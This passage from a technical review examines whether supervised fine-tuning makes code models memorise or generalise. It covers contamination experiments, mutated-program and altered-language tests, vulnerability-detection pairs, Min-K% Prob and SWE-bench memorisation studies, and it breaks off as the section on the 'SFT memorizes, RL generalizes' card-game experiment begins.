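Similarity changed much more. After SFT, the average similarity between Llama's answers to the rewritten tasks and the old reference solutions rose from 0.1922 to 0.4087. This rise accounts for most of the increase in Llama's HMI, which works out at about 0.07 before SFT and 0.18 after. If only similarity had changed, HMI would have reached about 0.15.

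A doubling of similarity is unlikely to be noise, but it may not be harmful either. The reference solutions in a benchmark tend to share conventions, such as how they import libraries, check inputs and arrange the steps of a function. A model trained on about 900 of them will probably adopt those conventions, so its code will look more like all the reference solutions, including ones it has never seen. If similarity to the new solutions rose as much as similarity to the old ones, the model would have learned a style. The current HMI leaves out that comparison, so the held-out result is ambiguous.

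Another weakness of the comparison with PPO is that SFT used a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the PPO rate, and the PPO objective also penalised drifting from the starting model. A model that has changed less will keep more of its old coding behaviour, however it was trained. A fairer test would compare SFT and PPO checkpoints that had moved equally far from the starting model or reached the same accuracy.

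The two methods also learned from different amounts of code. SFT used one reference solution per task, whereas PPO learned from the model's own varied attempts. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT generalises much better when its training data contains as many correct rollouts as RL gets. Some of PPO's apparent advantage could therefore come from its data.

### Independent evidence from 2026

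No other group appears to have repeated either experiment by December 2026. The closest work is Kocyigit and Yildirim's *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), which studied how SFT and RL affect answers that appeared earlier in a model's training. They continued pretraining two versions of each of four small models, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Gemma 3, on 25 billion tokens. For only one version of each model, they included five copies of the test problems from MBPP and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, within the first 2 billion tokens.

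By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated copies had lost nearly all their advantage. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both the contaminated and clean copies on the benchmarks' own training problems, which did not include the leaked ones. They used either SFT or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method that compares several attempts at the same problem, with roughly the same number of updates for each. The advantage returned, and on MBPP the contaminated copies scored more than two percentage points above the clean ones. The gap was usually wider after SFT than after GRPO.

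Kocyigit and Yildirim then tested the models on HumanEval, which had not been leaked. SFT did not widen the gap there, but GRPO did. They infer that SFT brings back the leaked answers, while GRPO also turns the leaked material into more general skill. As in the 2025 rewriting experiment, SFT raised scores on particular problems without a matching gain on others. The result also suggests that SFT can raise a benchmark score by making previously memorized answers accessible, even when the fine-tuning data is clean.

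The measured effects are small, though. For scores around 40% on MBPP's 500 test problems, the study's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about six points on either side of the difference between two models. For HumanEval's 164 problems, the margin is more than ten points. The formula treats the two scores as independent, which probably makes the intervals too wide, because both models answer the same problems. But the intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which Kocyigit and Yildirim did not measure. HumanEval also differs from MBPP in difficulty. For mathematics they had a closer match in GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems. The pattern was the same there, and the contaminated models' advantage grew after GRPO but not after SFT.

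## Does a model that writes working code know what the code does?

In the tests so far, a model has to write a program, which it can sometimes do from memory. In other tests, the model is given a finished program and may have to predict its output for a given input, find a faulty line, or judge whether it always gives the same results as another program. Researchers can alter the program first so that a remembered answer is wrong.

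Most of this research tests released models, so it can show whether a model can tell what code does, but not which stage of training taught it to. Only a few studies address SFT directly, by comparing differently trained copies of a model, and they are discussed after the tests.

### Reading one short program

The even-numbers function, written as a loop, is enough to show how the alterations work.

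```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total = total + n
    return total
```

| Version | What changes | Output for [5, 2, 8, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 10 |
| Renamed | `nums`, `total` and `n` become `v1`, `v2` and `v3` | 10 |
| Restructured | A `while` loop with a counter replaces the `for` loop | 10 |
| Changed operator | `==` becomes `!=` | 8 |
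| Changed language | The text stays the same, but `+` now means subtraction | −10 |

A model that recognises the function as "add up the even numbers" and ignores the details will answer 10 every time. Renaming and restructuring the code therefore catch only a model that can't recognise the function once it looks unfamiliar. Changing the operator also catches a model that recognises the function but ignores the details. If the model still answers 10 after that change, it has probably ignored the new operator, because 10 is the original program's output and a slip in arithmetic would usually give some other number.

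Testing whether a model can judge if two programs are equivalent uses both kinds of change. The restructured version behaves exactly like the original, although it looks different. Changing the operator alters the program's behavior with a one-character edit. A model that judges by resemblance gets both comparisons with the original wrong.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) describes a harder form of output prediction, in which the program uses a value hidden from the model. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and returns 8 when the input is 3. To predict the output for 4, the model must first work out that the hidden number is 5.

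### Predicting the output of altered programs

In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. They had GPT-4o write 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, which the models had probably seen in many forms. They also assembled 100 programs at random from a small set of list operations, which the models had probably never seen.

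They then made mutated versions of each program by changing one operator, keyword or number. From the versions that ran without error and gave a different output for the test input, they chose the one whose executed lines most closely matched the original's, so that it would take about as much work to trace. Besides accuracy, they measured reversion, which is how often a model gives the original program's output when shown the mutated program.

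| Model | Common functions, original | Common functions, mutated | Reversion on mutated | Random programs, original | Random programs, mutated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
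| o3-mini | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0% | 95.7% | 3.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% |

The first three models lost a lot of accuracy on the mutated common functions, and most of their wrong answers were the original program's output. Mutation barely lowered their accuracy on the random programs, so mutation alone doesn't make a program harder. Together, these results are better evidence of recall than the HMI, because they don't depend on how similar two programs look.

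The last three are reasoning models, and they were close to perfect on everything. They still recognised the common functions. When Yang and colleagues showed them both versions and asked which one they were more confident about, they chose the original at least 95% of the time. The older models also preferred the original, but unlike the reasoning models, they often answered as if they had been given it when they had been given a different program.

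Remembering particular programs can't explain all of the older models' errors. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 89.4% to 79.6% when the solutions were mutated, even for programming contests held after its training data ended. New contest solutions contain many old coding patterns, and GPT-4o may have relied on those patterns instead of following the code.

The reasoning models learned through RL to write long reasoning traces, but they also differ from the older models in age, size and data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made them better. Yang and colleagues asked the older models to reason step by step too, so writing out some steps isn't enough by itself.

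*Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* measures how models' scores change when programs are rewritten without changing their output. On CRUXEval, replacing variable names with `var1`, `var2` and so on lowered the scores of seven of the ten models by only one to two percentage points, though StarCoder2 15B, an older model, lost 20.7 points. Rewriting numbers as simple arithmetic, such as `7 - 2` for `5`, appeared to lower scores much more, and DeepSeek V3 fell from 65.8% to 46.7%. But only 455 of the 800 programs contained a number to rewrite, while the original score seems to cover all 800. If those 455 programs were already harder than the rest, the drop overstates the effect. The same problem affects the loop changes, which applied to 306 programs. The renaming result is more reliable because renaming applied to 785.

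### Finding the faulty line

A model can predict a program's output by following one path through it, but to find a fault it has to compare the program with its purpose. In *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) planted single faults in 637 Python and 670 Java programs averaging about 250 lines. The faults were of four kinds: a loop that runs one step too few or too many, a misplaced return, a swapped arithmetic operator and a swapped Boolean operator.

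Nine models received the faulty programs with a description of what each should do, and had to name the faulty line. Whenever a model succeeded, the team edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked the model again. The models failed to find the same fault in 78% of these second attempts.

| Edit | Share of previously found faults that models found again |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 28.7% |
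| Misleading comments | 24.6% |
| Code that never runs | 18.5% |
| All three | 15.8% |

The 78% figure probably overstates the effect of the edits, because the procedure doesn't include a second attempt at the unedited program. It selects only faults that the model found once, and a model whose answers vary will miss some of those on a second attempt even if the code hasn't changed. For example, a model that finds a particular fault in 30% of its attempts will miss it in 70% of repeat attempts.

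The answer format may also contribute. Haroon and colleagues scored answers by line number, so a model that recognised the fault but miscounted the lines got no credit. Changing the order of functions in the Java programs reduced accuracy by 83%, although it added no code. Renaming variables, which keeps the lines in the same order, reduced accuracy the least. Miscounting could also help explain why half of the faults the models found were in the first quarter of the program and only 18% were in the last quarter.

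Even so, fault localisation reveals weaknesses that output prediction does not. QwQ-32B predicted the output of 95.7% of the mutated list functions, but it found only 29% of the swapped arithmetic operators in Haroon and colleagues' Python programs and under 5% in the Java ones. The model evidently finds it much easier to trace a short function on a given input than to check a long program against a description.

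### Changing the rules of the language

A model can notice a changed operator and still rely on its usual knowledge of Python. That knowledge no longer helps if the language itself changes. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models programs in a small C-like language, along with its complete formal rules. In one variant, familiar operators trade meanings, so `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". In another, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. In a preliminary test, most of the models matched the formal rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so the notation was not the main obstacle.

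The main task was to predict the final value of every variable. On short human-written programs, o3-mini was right 100% of the time under the ordinary rules, 84% with the new symbols and 41% with the swapped meanings. GPT-5-mini scored 99%, 94% and 79%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores hardly changed, at 100%, 94% and 97%.

For most models, swapped meanings were harder than unfamiliar symbols. This suggests that habit was the main problem, because a model needs the rules to interpret an unfamiliar symbol but can easily read `+` as addition without them. The notation used for the rules also affects the result. With swapped meanings, QwQ-32B scored 71% with one formal notation and 7% with another.

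Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on computer-generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, scoring 69% under the ordinary rules, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped meanings. Rare lapses in following the rules could account for much of the decline. The median short program assigns a value to a variable 9 times as it runs, and the median long one does so 86 times. A model that slips back into the old meaning in 1% of assignments would get through 91% of programs with 9 assignments without a slip, but only 42% of programs with 86.

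In a simpler follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers had models predict only whether a program would run or break a rule and, if it broke one, which. They planted errors such as division by zero or a `break` outside a loop. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the best open models they tested, scored 99% on short programs under the ordinary rules and 77% with swapped meanings. On the long generated programs, it scored 89% and 58%.

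This time, new symbols were usually harder than swapped meanings. On the short programs, the median drop was 32 points for new symbols and 19 for swapped meanings. This is probably because swapping operators leaves words such as `break` and `continue` unchanged, so a model can still spot a misplaced `break` without reading the new rules. Some errors are also clerical. For example, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder operation with a divisor of zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, which counted as a failure.

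Both changed-language studies tested only released models, and neither included the strongest models of late 2026. Their tests are also stricter than ordinary programming. A programmer who knows what `+` does in Python might also make mistakes when told that it now subtracts.

### Does training a model to write code teach it to read code?

*CODERL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares differently trained versions of the same model. It first reports that RL rewarding only working programs improved a model's ability to infer the final values of a program's variables by just 4%.

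The CodeRL+ method adds a reading task to training. When one of the model's programs fails its tests, the training system records the final value of each variable. It then shows the model the failed program and its input and asks for those values. The reward is the share of values the model gets right. These questions make up about 40% of each training batch, and the rest are ordinary programming problems.

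The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The code writing score is the average pass@1 on three benchmarks. For the last column, the model has to work out the correct output from a problem's description without seeing a program.

| Training | Code writing | Output prediction from code | Output prediction from description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.8% | 60.8% | 48.8% |
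| RL on code writing only (GRPO) | 60.9% | 66.0% | 48.4% |
| CodeRL+ | 63.7% | 85.0% | 53.2% |
| SFT on reasoning traces (OlympicCoder) | 50.6% | 68.5% | 31.1% |
| SFT on reasoning traces (OCR-Qwen-7B) | 57.7% | 44.1% | 28.3% |
| SFT on predicting inputs and outputs (CODEI/O) | 51.6% | 57.2% | 41.3% |

Rewarding only code writing raised output prediction scores by 5.2 points. CodeRL+ raised them by 24.2 points and also produced the best code, even though it used fewer programming problems over the same number of training steps. Training the model to predict only a program's output, instead of the values of its variables, gave worse results on all tasks.

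The other two models in the study improved much less at output prediction. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RL on code writing alone reduced output prediction from 40.7% to 26.9%, and CodeRL+ brought it only to 40.9%, but CodeRL+ raised the model's code-writing score from 30.9% to 42.1%. On Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, output prediction rose from 31.1% to 34.9% and code writing from 33.5% to 43.4%. Adding execution questions improved code writing in all three models, but only one became much better at output prediction, so better output prediction can't fully explain the better code.

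The SFT rows are the most relevant to what imitation teaches. None of the three fine-tuned models wrote better code than the starting model, and only OlympicCoder became better at predicting code's output. CODEI/O became slightly worse at this, even though its fine-tuning data consisted of that kind of task.

These rows are not a controlled test of SFT. Jiang and colleagues state that all the methods started from the same model, but the fine-tuned versions came from other groups and used different data. The evaluation also always took the most probable next token, which can make models that write long traces repeat themselves endlessly. Yang and colleagues used random sampling for QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 to avoid this. The fine-tuned models' scores may therefore be too low.

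Jiang and colleagues also looked inside the models for information about what a program does. They used probes, simple statistical models that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict the value a variable would hold when the program ran. At every layer, the probes made smaller errors on the CodeRL+ model than on the starting model or the one trained only to write code. A probe can show that information is present, but the model may not use it when writing a program.

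CodeRL+ would be more convincing evidence of understanding if its gains held on mutated programs, where a memorised answer would be wrong. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* compares performance before and after SFT, but it doesn't test this because its edits leave the output unchanged. Combining new loops, rewritten numbers and random variable names removed nearly all of the benefit of fine-tuning. The memorised answers were still correct, so the model apparently failed to recall them once the code looked different.

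### A flawed function and its corrected twin

Security research offers a test closer to everyday use, which is whether a model can detect vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, and the fix is often small. For example, a function may copy a user's text into memory without checking its length, and the fix adds that check. A model that understands the flaw should flag the original code but not the fixed version, even though the two are almost identical.

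Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to study SFT directly in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*. They fine-tuned five models to detect vulnerabilities, using two kinds of data. One paired each flawed function with its corrected version, and the other paired it with an unrelated harmless function. They trained some copies to give only a verdict and others to write a reasoning trace first.

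Without traces, the detectors scored well at distinguishing flawed functions from unrelated ones, but they also flagged many of the corrected versions. Their performance fell after edits that didn't affect security. One would expect these results from detectors that had learned what vulnerable code tends to look like. Flawed and unrelated functions differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the flaw, and the training loss doesn't penalize a model for using those differences.

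Huang and colleagues also report that the detectors did worse when the flawed and corrected versions were more alike, but this effect is very weak. The correlations were below 0.1 in size, so textual similarity accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks.

Training on reasoning traces reduced these failures, but the detectors then missed more real flaws, so some of the apparent improvement may come from flagging less code. The traces often contained mistakes about the order in which code runs or made-up descriptions of what library functions do.

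Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 released models on 1,000 pairs of functions. They trained none of the models, but their scoring method is also useful for fine-tuned detectors. Suppose a detector flags each function with probability p, whatever the code contains. It judges a pair correctly with probability p(1 − p) and gets it backwards with the same probability. At p = 0.5, both rates are 25%. Subtracting the backwards pairs from the correct ones gives any such detector a net score of zero.

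For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.2 judged 11.1% of the pairs correctly and flagged both versions in 81.9%. It still had the highest F1 score of the seven commercially hosted models. F1 is a common measure that treats the functions separately and can give a high score to a detector that flags almost everything. Grok 4.3 did best of those seven on pairs, judging 25.4% correctly.

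Training models specifically for security didn't appear to help. The seven models tuned this way had net scores between −0.03 and 0.04, while 15 of the 61 open models scored above 0.05. The general instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.12 and its base model −0.02, so some post-training does help, although that comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT.

Showing a model the safe and vulnerable versions of a program together makes the task more like judging equivalence, but it can also introduce a new shortcut. In *SV-TrustEval-C* (2025), doing so raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 60.7% to 86.2% on familiar code but lowered it from 36.9% to 12.3% on altered code. The familiar code came from Juliet, a collection that often places safe and vulnerable code side by side, and the model seems to have recognised that arrangement.

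Developers can also include the corrected versions of flawed functions in training. *PatchCon* (2026) trains a detector to distinguish each flawed function from its repaired version and gives these pairs extra weight. In *Learning to Focus* (2025), giving detectors only selected parts of the code raised the share of correctly judged pairs by an average of 241%, but a relative gain that large is much easier to achieve when the initial share is low.

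A model can score low on pairs of flawed and corrected code without having missed anything visible in the code. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and many datasets assume that the version before a security fix was flawed. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore trained probes on the internal activity of six models. On pairs of equal length, the probes ranked the flawed version above the corrected one 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a method that used only word frequencies. The models' own verdicts were right 50% to 57% of the time on the same kind of ranking, with ties counted as coin flips.

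The models' internal activity therefore contains information that their verdicts don't reflect. But the probes respond to code that a repair adds, and they may have learned that an extra check usually marks the corrected version. A probe could rank most pairs correctly that way without representing why the missing check was dangerous.

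## How much had the model memorised before fine-tuning began?

A fine-tuned model that recalls a solution may have learned it from the fine-tuning data or from the far larger pretraining data, which often includes public benchmarks and the repositories they draw on. Testing only the fine-tuned model can't separate the two sources. The HMI doesn't help either, because it isn't meant to show what a model was trained on.

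If the fine-tuning examples were already in the pretraining data, a researcher may blame SFT for memorisation that happened earlier. If the test problems were in the pretraining data, SFT may only make memorised answers easier to retrieve, and the higher score can look like a new skill. To avoid either mistake, researchers need to measure the base model too.

### The same passages before and after fine-tuning

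Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, made this comparison for StarCoder2, an open code model with public training data. They fine-tuned three sizes of the model for three epochs on 20,000 Java files that should not have been in its training data, because their licences had kept them out and near-copies of pretraining files had been excluded. They then gave each model 100 tokens from a fine-tuning passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly.

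| Times the passage appears in the fine-tuning data | 3 billion parameters, before | 3 billion, after | 15 billion parameters, before | 15 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Twice | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| Three times | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than three times | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

Without the first measurement, we would attribute all of the 63.1% in the bottom row to SFT, which added only 36.8 points. The base models could complete so many passages because the most repeated ones were often boilerplate. In one sample of 917 passages, the smallest base model reproduced 120, of which 107 were licence notices. The same notices appear at the top of many other Java files, so the model could have learned them without seeing these particular files.

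SFT caused little memorisation of text that appeared only once, raising it by 2.5 to 5.2 points after three epochs. A fine-tuning set without duplicates should therefore leave few verbatim copies in the model, though it could still lead to looser kinds of memorisation.

Fine-tuning also made text memorised during pretraining harder to extract. Given 250 tokens of a repeated pretraining passage, the largest model completed 54.9% of passages before SFT and 23.5% afterwards. Text the model can no longer complete may still influence it, as in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, where SFT restored an advantage that had almost vanished. An ordinary score for the base model can therefore miss contamination too.

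Contamination is even harder to detect if one waits until the end of training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that RL made every detection method tested less effective on models that had seen the test questions during SFT, even though the models had not forgotten the questions.

### Measuring confidence with Min-K% Prob

An extraction test only counts exact copies. Min-K% Prob instead measures how confidently a model predicts a text, using the tokens it finds least likely:

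Min-K% Prob = − average over tokens i in M of log π(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

M is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities under the model. A low score means that even these tokens were not very surprising. The method leaves out the other tokens because many of them, such as the colon at the end of a loop's first line, are easy to predict in any program.

Take the ten tokens of `for n in nums: total = total + n`, with made-up probabilities from two models.

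| Token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| `for` | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| `n` | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| `in` | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| `nums` | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| `:` | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| `total` | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| `=` | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| `total` | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| `+` | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| `n` | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With K = 20, M contains two tokens. For model A they are the first `n` and `=`, which contribute 1.20 and 0.92, so its score is 1.06. For model B they are `=` and `for`, which contribute 0.22 and 0.16, so its score is 0.19.

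Model B may have seen this exact line or many similar loops, and the score is the same either way. Interpreting the score requires comparing it with the score on text that the model has not seen but that is otherwise just as predictable.

### The "memorization barrier"

*Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculated Min-20% Prob for two fine-tuning sets. OriGen has 222,075 examples in Verilog, a language for designing circuits, and Evol-CodeAlpaca-V1 has about 111,000 tasks in Python and other languages. For comparison, the paper used TOFU, a set of profiles of invented authors.

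The two models tested, DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct-v1.5 and Llama 3 8B, already predicted much of the code with high confidence, and their scores before fine-tuning overlapped substantially with their scores afterwards. The models predicted TOFU much less confidently before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had already memorised much of the fine-tuning data. They argue that this traps SFT in a poor solution, an effect they call the "memorization barrier".

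Their main evidence is that a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on OriGen had a substantially higher pass@1 on VerilogEval, a set of circuit-design problems, after they removed the 10% of training examples that looked most memorised. Removing 10% was best for this model's pass@1, but the best amount was 30% for its pass@5 and about 20% for CodeLlama's pass@1.

Because the right amount is hard to know in advance, they propose a remedy that keeps all the data. It adds an information bottleneck, a penalty that discourages the model from carrying forward details of the input that don't help predict the answer. During training, an extra component turns the activity h of one of the model's middle layers into a compressed version z. The model then minimises

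L(SFT) + α [KL(q(z | h) ‖ p(z)) − β log π(y | z)]

The KL term measures how far q, the distribution of z, departs from p, a fixed distribution that is the same for every problem. It therefore penalises z for keeping any detail about a particular problem. The last term rewards z for retaining what is needed to predict the reference answer y, and α and β weight these two terms. The table shows the DeepSeek model's results on VerilogEval's human-written problems.

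| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | All ten samples pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.6% | 44.2% | 24.4% |
| Ordinary SFT on OriGen | 42.6% | 57.8% | 27.6% |
| SFT with the bottleneck | 52.0% | 55.8% | 48.1% |

The bottleneck raised pass@1 by more than nine points but slightly lowered pass@10. It made the model more reliable, which is useful in practice, but didn't increase the number of problems it could solve at least occasionally. The supposed barrier, however, stops a model from acquiring new knowledge. Ordinary SFT had already raised pass@10 by more than 13 points, so the barrier can't have held the model back much in that respect.

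When Llama 3 8B was trained on Evol-CodeAlpaca-V1, the bottleneck gave a smaller gain, raising pass@1 on HumanEval from 56.7% with ordinary SFT to 61.6%. Some of the other results contain errors. CodeLlama's pass@10 on the human-written circuit problems is lower than its pass@5 after both kinds of fine-tuning, which is impossible because ten samples include five. DeepSeek's HumanEval scores after ordinary SFT correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 156, but HumanEval has 164 problems. The scores on the human-written circuit problems also fit a total of 156, so someone may have copied results from the wrong benchmark.

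### Memorised or merely predictable?

The DeepSeek model came out in early 2024, before OriGen, which was released later that year, so its training data probably did not include OriGen's problem-solution pairs in their current form. The training data may have included the public circuit code from which those pairs were derived, but then the model would have been familiar with the material without having memorised the pairs.

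The DeepSeek model had already been instruction-tuned, or trained to answer requests, so it was not strictly a base model either. Some of its confidence on question-and-answer data could come from that training.

Both fine-tuning sets are also largely machine-written. Evol-CodeAlpaca is named after the Evol-Instruct method, which Djiré and colleagues describe as starting with tasks generated by a language model and having a model develop them further. Such text tends to use common phrasings and conventional code, which another language model can predict without having seen the text before.

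TOFU is synthetic too, but its profiles contain invented names and biographical details that no model could guess. Min-20% Prob scores only the least predictable fifth of the tokens, which will include those details. A large gap between TOFU and ordinary code would therefore appear even if the model had seen neither. A fairer comparison would use new Verilog examples written in the same way as OriGen. For the DeepSeek model, OriGen comes close to such a set, and it still looked memorised.

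The pruning result doesn't settle whether the models had memorised the code before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compare different amounts of pruning, but they don't report what happens when they remove 10% of the examples at random. The examples with the lowest scores may simply be the most repetitive or trivial, and removing such examples can improve a dataset whether or not the model has memorised them. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful, because examples that a model already predicts confidently add little to the loss and barely change its parameters. The study does establish that the models were unusually confident about this code and that dropping the most predictable examples helped.

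### Naming the buggy file without seeing the code

A better test is to ask the model for information it should not be able to work out. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) did this in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. They gave ten models the project's name and the bug report, but no access to the code, and asked which file needed to change. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched any file changed in the real repair.

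The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the bugs. Liang and colleagues report a top score of 53% on projects outside the benchmark, but their chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. Some bug reports mention a file path, so the team also scored the models on only the reports without a path or import statement. The table shows o3's results.

| Source of the bugs | All reports | Reports without a path |
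|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer bugs from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven popular projects outside SWE-bench | 55% | 47% |

A high score alone is weak evidence of memorisation. An experienced Django developer could often name the right file from a bug report because they know how the project is organised. The report may also contain the fix itself. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review that found the solution in the issue text or comments for about a third of successful repairs on SWE-bench.

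The newer bugs are a more useful comparison because they come from the same projects. If o3 knew only how those projects were organised, it should have done about as well on the newer bugs, but its score fell by 17 points. On entirely different projects, it fell by only another four. This suggests that the model had some knowledge of the particular bugs, but newer bugs may also be harder, and human reviewers had selected the Verified problems for their clear descriptions.

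Liang and colleagues also removed the functions that needed repair, asked the models to write them again, and measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also appeared in the real code. The share was 34.9% for Claude 4 Opus on SWE-bench Verified, but 18.2% on newer bugs from the same projects. In another test, they gave models the code just before a repaired section. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one repaired section exactly for 31.6% of the bugs, and o3-mini did so for 11.7%. Some of these matches could be good guesses, because a repair can be a single obvious line and this test had no comparison with unseen bugs.

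OpenAI later produced evidence that guessing can't explain. It had GPT-5 question three models about each bug for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Given only a bug's ID, Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of the bug's description and fix, including the line numbers. For another bug, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. These models must have seen at least some of the benchmark's material during training.

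However, a model may have seen a repair without relying on it. OpenAI found one case that comes close to showing that a model relied on what it had seen. The tests for a Django bug required a parameter called `edit_only`, but the bug's description did not. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning trace that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1, and it solved the problem.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen and colleagues found that every model they examined showed some sign of recall for more than 65% of the bugs, and recall of the actual repair or its tests for more than 18%. The second figure is more informative because the first includes the shallowest levels of recall.

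Developers have started to adjust for memorisation. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens several versions of SWE-bench for signs of it and leaves the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

### Does familiarity raise the score?

Djiré and colleagues define a model's memorisation advantage as how much better it performs on material it has seen than on similar material it has not. They estimated this for eight code models on 19 benchmarks. Their proxy was the largest drop in performance between successive rewordings or renamings.

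The drop depended strongly on the task. It was typically 0.2 to 0.4 for writing programs, 0.4 to 0.7 for writing tests and below 0.3 for summarising code. Two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of contamination had surprisingly small drops. The drop was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other sets of bugs. It was below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their repairs. Djiré and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to generalise from these two sets, though heavy repetition could also produce small drops.

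The low advantage measured on CVEFixes may have a simpler explanation, which is that the detector calls nearly every function vulnerable, as many released models do. Such a detector will give the same verdict after someone renames the variables, so its measured advantage would be close to zero even if it had learned nothing about security.

The measure will also usually be above zero even where there is no real effect, because it takes the largest of several differences, each based on only three answers per version, and at least one of them is likely to be positive by chance. Comparing models on one benchmark is therefore safer than reading a single value as the amount memorised. Even then, a high value shows only that a model is sensitive to wording or names, and linking that to memory requires knowledge of the training data.

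Chen and colleagues estimated the advantage more directly by disguising the SWE-bench repositories. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did. Four models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. Renaming caused most of the loss. The three models tested on renaming alone lost 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug reports lowered their scores by at most two.

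The new names may also be less informative. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. To check whether the disguise itself made the task harder, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 newer bugs that GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen. The model solved 17.27% of them whether or not they were disguised.

This is the right kind of control, but 17.27% of 110 bugs is only 19. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model's success rate had fallen by about a quarter, from 46.8% to 35.6%. The same proportional drop on the newer bugs would have meant four or five fewer successes, a difference that chance could easily hide.

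Another way to estimate the advantage is to remove the problems that a detector flags as contaminated and measure how far scores fall. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that this lowered the ten leading systems' scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% of their original value. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, the largest drop was 55.9%. The drops on SWE-bench Verified were largest for bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, where every leading system lost more than 20%. Memorised repairs would matter most on such hard problems. But if the detector tends to flag problems with easily predicted repairs, it would also remove the ones that models solve most often, and scores would then fall even without contamination.

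## Where does the claim that supervised training memorises and reinforcement learning generalises come from?

Contamination makes it hard to tell from public benchmarks what a later training stage taught a model. Researchers can partly avoid this by using a task whose rules they control, then training the model under one rule and testing it under another. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did this with a card game and a street-navigation task in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, whose title became the slogan.

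Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, that RL based on human preferences generalised better than SFT but produced less varied answers. The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises spread quickly. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* calls it "a prevailing narrative" and disputes it, while *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) accepts it and proposes a mechanism inside the model to explain it.

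Chu and colleagues compared more SFT with RL after SFT. They first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that accepts text and images, some SFT on each task. From that checkpoint, they trained one copy with more SFT and another with PPO, the RL algorithm that Zhang and colleagues later used on code.

### The card game

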